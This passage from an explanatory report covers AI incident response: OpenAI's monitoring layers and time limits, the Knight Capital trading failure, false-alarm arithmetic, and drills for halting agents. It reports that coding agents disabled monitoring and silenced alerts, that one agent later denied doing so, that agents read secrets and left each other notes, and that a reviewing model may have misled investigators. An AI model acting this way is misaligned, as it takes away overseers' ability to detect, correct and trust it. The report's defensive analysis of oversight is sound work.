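There was so much to read that the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. An investigator who has to rely on AI should at least repeat the most important searches with an unrelated model.

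### OpenAI's new time limits

After the incident, OpenAI set time limits on two of the four parts. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the paged staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps took their full time, the 500 agents in the example would take 3.6 million actions in that hour.

Even so, if the rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, OpenAI would have paused the runs by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. This assumes staff could have identified the runs in half an hour. If they couldn't, they would have had to pause every evaluation that used the package server. A time limit on decisions therefore needs a fallback for cases where nobody knows which agent is responsible, such as pausing everything that shares the affected system.

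The planned automatic shutdown was not yet in place in August, when OpenAI described fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as its end goal.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four layers of detectors and automated investigators that run before any human responds. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat it.

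Recorded incidents can make a monitor look better than it is. OpenAI used what it learned from the Hugging Face incident to make its monitoring better at finding the same kinds of behaviour in its review of past training and evaluation runs.

Agents can also remove the monitors. *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor* (Kovacs, 2026) reports two internal incidents in which OpenAI's coding agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. One of the agents later denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

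A monitor that no longer exists raises no alarms, so people may assume nothing is wrong. The staged violation that tests a monitor before an evaluation could therefore run every hour, with a separate system to page someone if the expected alert does not arrive. A missing monitor would then go unnoticed for about an hour at most.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm.

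In the days before, Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the setting that should have switched on the new code switched on the old function instead. A change in 2005 had disabled the part of the function that detected when an order was complete, so the server kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second.

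Knight's systems began e-mailing a group of staff about the fault at 8:01 am and sent 97 messages before the market opened at 9:30. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. As with OpenAI's message board, which a team saw in May, the right information existed but didn't reach anyone who would act on it.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one of Knight's accounts. Their monitoring program did not display the account's limit, raised no automatic alarm, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for such incidents. Its technicians looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse by bringing back the old function on those servers too.

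Knight would have lost much less money if it had halted trading at the start instead of searching for the cause. It lost an average of about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. It would also suit the hospital supplier to halt the ordering agent before looking for the bad file.

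An automatic limit could have acted even sooner. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, reaching about $6.65 billion by the end. Even if they grew more slowly at first, a working limit would probably have tripped within seconds. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, so it knew how to build one.

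US trading rules already required such controls. The SEC's market access rule, which it adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have:

- limits on credit or capital that block orders automatically once a customer or the firm exceeds them;
- checks that block mistaken orders, including orders of an unreasonable size or price and apparent duplicates;
- regular reviews of whether the controls work, with a yearly certificate from the chief executive.

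As described here, the rule relies mainly on interlocks, and the SEC's point about when to disconnect adds the human kill switch. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost, so the rule probably adds little to the financial motive for good controls. Its main benefit may be to make firms look for gaps before an accident.

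Knight had missed an earlier chance to do that. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that problem without checking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. OpenAI's repair of the package server in July 2026 was similarly narrow.

### Should a person or a program pull the switch?

Knight's case favours automatic triggers, because a single number defined the danger. The evidence from OpenAI is less clear. Automatically pausing every run after an alert like the one on 27 June would have been better than what the on-call staff decided, but nobody knows how many harmless runs would also have been paused.

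Dangerous behaviour is rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a platform runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, of which two are dangerous. The monitor catches 95% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A slower second check then examines each alarm, keeping 95% of the real ones and dismissing 98% of the false ones.

| | Dangerous sessions flagged per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
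|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 1.9 | 100 | 2% |
| Monitor and second check | 1.8 | 2 | 47% |

The monitor alone would raise an alarm about every 14 minutes, and if each took ten minutes to review, people would spend a total of 17 hours a day on them. The second check makes the workload manageable, provided the two checks don't share weaknesses.

Whether to act on an alarm before a person has reviewed it depends on the costs. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are real, *H* the harm a dangerous agent would do while waiting for a person, and *C* the cost of pausing a harmless one until then. An automatic pause is worthwhile if

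*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

With the monitor alone, *H* must be about 53 times *C*. With the second check, it need only be about 1.1 times *C*.

Suppose pausing one session of the ordering agent for half an hour costs $20. An automatic pause is then worthwhile, even with the monitor alone, if a faulty agent could do more than about $1,050 of harm in that time, which an agent that can order two million gloves easily could. If pausing every agent on the platform costs $50,000, the potential harm must exceed about $2.6 million with the monitor alone, or $55,000 with the second check.

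So a program should usually pause a single session, and a person should usually decide whether to halt the whole platform. Both rules have exceptions. Pausing an agent that is booking a blood delivery may be very harmful, so a person or the fixed timetable should take over before the pause. And if hundreds of agents start misbehaving within a minute, *H* may be too long to wait for a person to decide.

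The best argument for human triggers is that people can respond to things no one has written a rule for. A team noticed the message board in late May, before OpenAI had a rule about agents leaving each other notes. The monitor in the example also misses one in 20 dangerous sessions, which somebody may notice another way. So any employee who sees something alarming should be able to pause an agent, even if a program handles the ordinary alarms.

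The best argument for automatic triggers is that people hesitate to stop a major test, because they would have to explain a mistaken stop to colleagues and letting the test run usually turns out to be right. OpenAI's planned shutdown would not correct that, because it acts only when nobody answers the page. For the most severe alerts, a company could let the program pause the work at once and require a second person to agree before it resumes. Responders could then take as long as they needed to investigate, because a paused agent can't do anything new.

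### Drills and what to measure

A drill should measure the whole time from the first sign, because a test that starts with the halt order leaves out detection and decision. At the hospital supplier, a manager could make a test agent place absurd orders with a supplier that has agreed to reject them. The duty officer would not know about it beforehand. The results might look like this:

| Measure | Example result |
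|---|---|
| Detection: first absurd order to page | 9 minutes |
| Decision: page to halt order | 22 minutes |
| Delivery: order to last stop at an enforcement point | 40 seconds |
| Confirmation: until somebody has accounted for every item | 3 hours |
| Share of work confirmed stopped after ten minutes | 54 of 60 items, or 90% |
| Survivors found in the following week | 3 |

The total time to stop matters most, but the separate times show where it can be shortened. In this case, a faster network would make almost no difference. It might help more to give the duty officer a written rule, such as "pause any agent whose orders exceed ten times last year's".

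The share confirmed stopped should count items of unknown status as still running, and it should be recalculated when more items are found to have kept running after the halt. If the three items found this way were missing from the inventory, there were 63 items to stop, so the true share after ten minutes was 54 of 63, or 86%.

Responders can count only the survivors they find, but the supplier can estimate how many they miss by planting some. Before the drill, an engineer hides 20 harmless jobs in places where real work might survive, such as an old queue, a copied model under another name or a child agent's account. If the responders find 16 of the 20, they are finding about 80% of what is there. If they also find eight real survivors, the likely total of real survivors is ten, so about two are still running. This estimate is probably too low, because an engineer can only hide jobs in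 places that somebody has thought of.

A few successful drills are only weak evidence of reliability. If ten drills in a row meet a 30-minute target, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The supplier can learn more from each drill by varying the conditions, such as by using a new duty officer, starting at 3 a.m., disabling a console or simulating two incidents at once. It should also record the slowest result as well as the average, since a real emergency is more likely to resemble a slow drill than an average one.

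Replaying recorded incidents, as OpenAI does, is a convenient way to test detection many times, but it doesn't test whether the person on call will wake up, understand the page and feel able to stop a colleague's work. The company has to page people without warning to test that.

The risk of frequent drills is that staff may assume a real alarm is another exercise. The duty officer's instructions should therefore be to pause the agent at every alarm before checking whether it is a drill.
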